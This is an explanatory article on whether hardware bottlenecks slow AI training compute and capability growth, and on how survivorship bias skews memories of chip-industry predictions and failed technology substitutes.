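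The evidence of a slowdown is stronger for individual training runs, but the data are worse. According to an article in Transformer, growth in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, paused partly because companies ran out of GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into better models, such as reasoning training. Developers have published little about their training compute since early 2025, so the fivefold trend may not describe 2026. If it has continued, someone should have trained a model with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by now.

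Training compute would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 if it grew about threefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, so the 2024 forecast doesn't depend on fivefold growth. *Slowdown After 2028*, an independent forecast, puts growth in the computing power of the largest training systems at about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026 and predicts slower growth after 2028.

### What capability trends can show

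AI models improved faster during the shortages than before them. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

This doesn't show that hardware bottlenecks are harmless, because compute, algorithms and training data all improved at the same time. Suppose the index rises steadily by 14 points a year while compute grows fivefold a year, and each tenfold increase in the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency adds a fixed number of points. That number is about 12 if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about 8 if they improve tenfold. Both cases fit the 14-point rise, but if compute stopped growing and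 algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by about 6 points a year in the first case and 8 in the second. If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, it would rise by less in both.

To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, researchers would need a period in which growth in compute slowed but progress in algorithms didn't, or the reverse. The arrival of reasoning models doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms, because developers also gave these models much more compute, both in later training and for answering questions.

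### Which predictions people remember

People who expect the industry to overcome bottlenecks often point to failed predictions of the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, many engineers doubted that light could print features much smaller than a micrometre, but chipmakers were printing them this way by about 1990. People remember these predictions because the industry that disproved them is still growing.

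Correct predictions of limits get less attention than wrong ones. Engineers foresaw the heat limit on bipolar circuits and the leakage limit on CMOS years in advance. Both components hit their limits much as expected, and computing continued with different designs. A forecaster who correctly predicts a component's limit can therefore still be wrong about total compute.

Abandoned substitutes are even easier to forget. IBM spent years on superconducting computers and gave up in 1983. In 2015, Intel and Micron announced a memory meant to fill the gap between DRAM and flash, and Intel began winding down its version in 2022. Suppose engineers try 20 substitutes and 5 succeed. If later accounts cover every success but only a fifth of the failures, readers will find 5 successes and 3 failures and think 63 percent of substitutes work, when the true figure is 25 percent.

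The chip industry's roadmap from around 2000 is a fairer sample because it was written in advance. It named several successors to the lithography of the time, including 157-nanometre light, EUV, X-rays, and projected beams of electrons or ions. Of these, only EUV reached volume production, about ten years late. Immersion lithography, which did most to fill the gap, became a serious candidate only in 2002. A forecaster who used the roadmap to identify the tightest constraint would have trusted EUV too much and missed immersion.

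One list can't give a reliable success rate, but it shows how the industry can keep growing even if most substitutes fail. If five independent substitutes each have a 20 percent chance of working, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. The chance is lower if they share a weakness, such as dependence on the same scarce machines.

Extending trends introduces a related bias, because forecasters tend to choose trends that have already lasted a long time. Airliners got faster for decades, but their cruising speeds have hardly changed since the early 1960s. Concorde flew twice as fast, and airlines retired it in 2003.
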